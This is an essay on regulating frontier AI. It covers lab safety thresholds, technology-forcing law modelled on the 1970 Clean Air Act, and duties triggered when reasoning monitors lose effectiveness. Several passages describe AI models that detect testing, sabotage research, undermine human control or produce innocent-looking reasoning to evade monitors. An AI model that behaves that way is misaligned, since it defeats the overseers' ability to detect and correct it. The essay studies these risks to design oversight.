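Under the July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the threshold for automated research is reached if models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. It is also reached if the pace of AI progress has doubled or is about to double, plausibly in large part because of automation. If progress normally equals a ninefold increase in effective compute each year, double that pace would be a $9^2 = 81$-fold increase each year. Anthropic revised this definition in April and again in July, and acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

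*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company told prospective investors on 10 November 2026 that it had met the threshold, based on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, said that model had probably not met the threshold. Both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other about the pace of research. METR had calculated from Anthropic's private figures that progress by mid-July was 1.97 times the baseline, against a threshold of 2. Yet most of the researchers involved, at both organisations, leaned towards thinking the company had not crossed it by then. A difference of 0.03 is too small to settle the question when people disagree about the baseline and about how much of the speed-up came from AI.

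Once Anthropic met the threshold, its policy called for measures such as keeping central records of all critical development work and having AI search them for trouble, but it did not require the company to stop. Zinner notes that Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications".

At the end of November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve safeguards, according to a TechCrunch report reposted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026). More than 100 employees moved to safety work, according to Constantin's *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (2026). The company's shares rose on the news, according to Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026). So a frontier company can delay a model briefly,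 but Anthropic chose the delay and its length itself, and it could change its mind.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, has stricter written requirements for the most capable models. It sets "High" and "Critical" levels for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. A model needs adequate safeguards before release at the High level and during development at the Critical level. For self-improvement at the Critical level, OpenAI promises to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. But it may relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable protection, provided it says so publicly and judges that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

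Under Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, revised in September 2025, the company reviews a safety case before releasing a model that has reached a "critical capability level". Like Anthropic and OpenAI, it decides for itself whether its model has reached the level and whether its evidence is good enough. None of the three companies makes release depend on explaining how the model works internally.

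### When nobody can do what the rule requires

Suppose a law forbids a company from using a model that can automate AI research until the company has explained the model well enough to rule out sabotage. If a model reaches that level and nobody can explain it well enough, the regulator can block the model's use, waive the duty or accept weaker evidence.

Stopping the model protects the public and gives the company a strong reason to pay for better science. But with today's methods, it would effectively ban every model above X for an unknown period. Developers would probably fight most over whether they had reached X, where the evidence is weakest. Amodei, who wants to slow AI down, still considers stopping its development "both infeasible and undesirable".

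A waiver would avoid the ban, but if the regulator grants one whenever no method exists, companies gain by not developing a method. A firm that spent heavily on interpretability would then be worse off than one that spent nothing, because its progress could bring the duty into force.

Accepting weaker evidence is the most practical choice, but also the easiest to abuse. Anthropic's policy already recommends "a strong argument" rather than a particular kind of proof, and acknowledges that people may differ greatly over what counts as a good one. The regulator could limit the damage by permitting less when the evidence is weaker. A company with only good behavioural tests and a mediocre audit of the model's internals might be allowed to run the model on isolated computers, under constant monitoring, but not to release it or let it train its successor. Officials would still have to judge the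 evidence, but their mistakes would do less harm.

### Cars that nobody could yet build

American carmakers faced a similar demand in 1970. The Clean Air Act of that year required new cars to emit 90 percent less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons (unburnt fuel) than 1970 models by the 1975 model year, and required a 90 percent cut in nitrogen oxides a year later. No company could do this in mass production. Lawyers call such a statute technology-forcing, because it sets the target first and leaves industry to find the means. A company risked a fine of up to $10,000 for each car it sold that didn't meet the standard.

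Congress let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) postpone a deadline by one year if the delay was in the public interest, the company had tried in good faith and the technology was not available. The carmakers applied in 1972 and the EPA refused. In 1973 a federal appeals court sent the decision back, partly because a mistaken refusal could harm the economy far more than a year's delay would harm the air. The EPA then granted the one-year delay but set interim limits, which were stricter in California.

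Most new American cars had a catalytic converter by the 1975 model year. It passes exhaust over metals such as platinum, which help turn carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons into carbon dioxide and water. Because lead ruins the catalyst, oil companies had to sell unleaded petrol. Further extensions followed, and in 1977 Congress postponed the full standards for hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide to 1980 and 1981 and relaxed the one for nitrogen oxides. The full standards therefore took effect years late, but the law still produced a large cut in emissions that the industry had said it could not make in time.

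The extensions are as useful a precedent as the original demand. A company had to apply for more time and show that it had tried to comply, and it had to meet interim limits instead of getting an exemption. A law on frontier models could likewise give developers more time to explain a model if they show that they have tried, and restrict the model's use in the meantime.

But the carmakers had a target they could measure. A technician runs a car through a fixed driving cycle on rollers, collects the exhaust and calculates the grams of each pollutant per mile, which for hydrocarbons was finally limited to 0.41. Understanding has no such unit, so a law could not meaningfully require a 90 percent reduction in what is unknown about a model. Engineers in 1970 also had experimental catalysts, whereas interpretability researchers do not know whether a full account of a frontier model is possible.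 Another year of dirty exhaust did limited harm, but the harm from another year with a dangerous model might not be limited.

Even exhaust tests can fail. From 2009 to 2015, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected the official test and ran the full pollution controls only during the test. Researchers discovered the excess emissions by measuring exhaust on the road. A frontier model may also detect when it is being tested, but no instrument can measure its intentions once it is in use.

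Technology-forcing would work better with a measurable target, such as the share of planted faults that a company's auditors find. The best tool in AuditBench reached 58 percent, so a target of 90 percent by a set year would be demanding but still meaningful. The regulator would have to plant the faults itself and keep changing them, or companies would get good at finding only familiar ones.

### Duties that begin when understanding is lost

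A rule could also add duties when people lose a way of understanding a model that they had before, rather than when the model becomes more capable. Readable reasoning is the obvious candidate, since developers and the UK AI Security Institute have found newer models harder to monitor. Google DeepMind put a version of this idea into its framework in 2025. At one level, the company would have an automated monitor read the model's written reasoning for signs that the model was undermining human control. A higher level begins when that monitoring is no longer enough to rule out the danger, and the company said it was still researching what to do then.

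This kind of trigger needs no theory of understanding. Examiners could instruct each new model to carry out some hidden misconduct and count how often a monitor that reads its reasoning notices. Suppose the monitor caught 90 of 100 cases with the old model and catches 70 of 100 with the new one. The standard error of the difference, which measures how much it would vary by chance, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{100} + \frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{100}} \approx 0.055,$$

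or 5.5 percentage points. A fall of 20 points is more than three times that, so chance is an unlikely explanation. A fall from 90 to 85 could easily be luck, and examiners would need about 350 runs of each model before a drop of that size reached twice its standard error.

The rule should compare each release with a fixed baseline, not with the previous release. If the trigger were a fall of 5 points from one release to the next, the monitor could lose 4 points with each of five releases, 20 in total, without triggering the rule. The rule would also need an absolute minimum. Otherwise it would burden only the more transparent companies, because a company whose models had never reasoned in readable text would have no readability to lose. Examiners should score whether the text reveals what the model does, not how innocent it sounds, to discourage developers from training models to write harmless-looking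 reasoning.

A company can also lose track of its own research. Anthropic warns in a filing, quoted by Zinner, that as Claude speeds up its work, the company "may lose visibility across certain processes", which could become hard for any group of people to understand and control. A rule could require companies to report what share of the changes to their training software a person has reviewed, and to add checks when that share falls below a set level. Companies could reach the required share by having staff approve changes they had barely read, so inspectors would have to plant errors in these changes too.

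A trigger based on loss has one large advantage over a duty to explain the whole model, because developers already know a way to comply without waiting for a scientific discovery. A company whose new model reasons unreadably can keep using the old one or train the new one differently. It might give up some capability by doing so, and competitors abroad might not.
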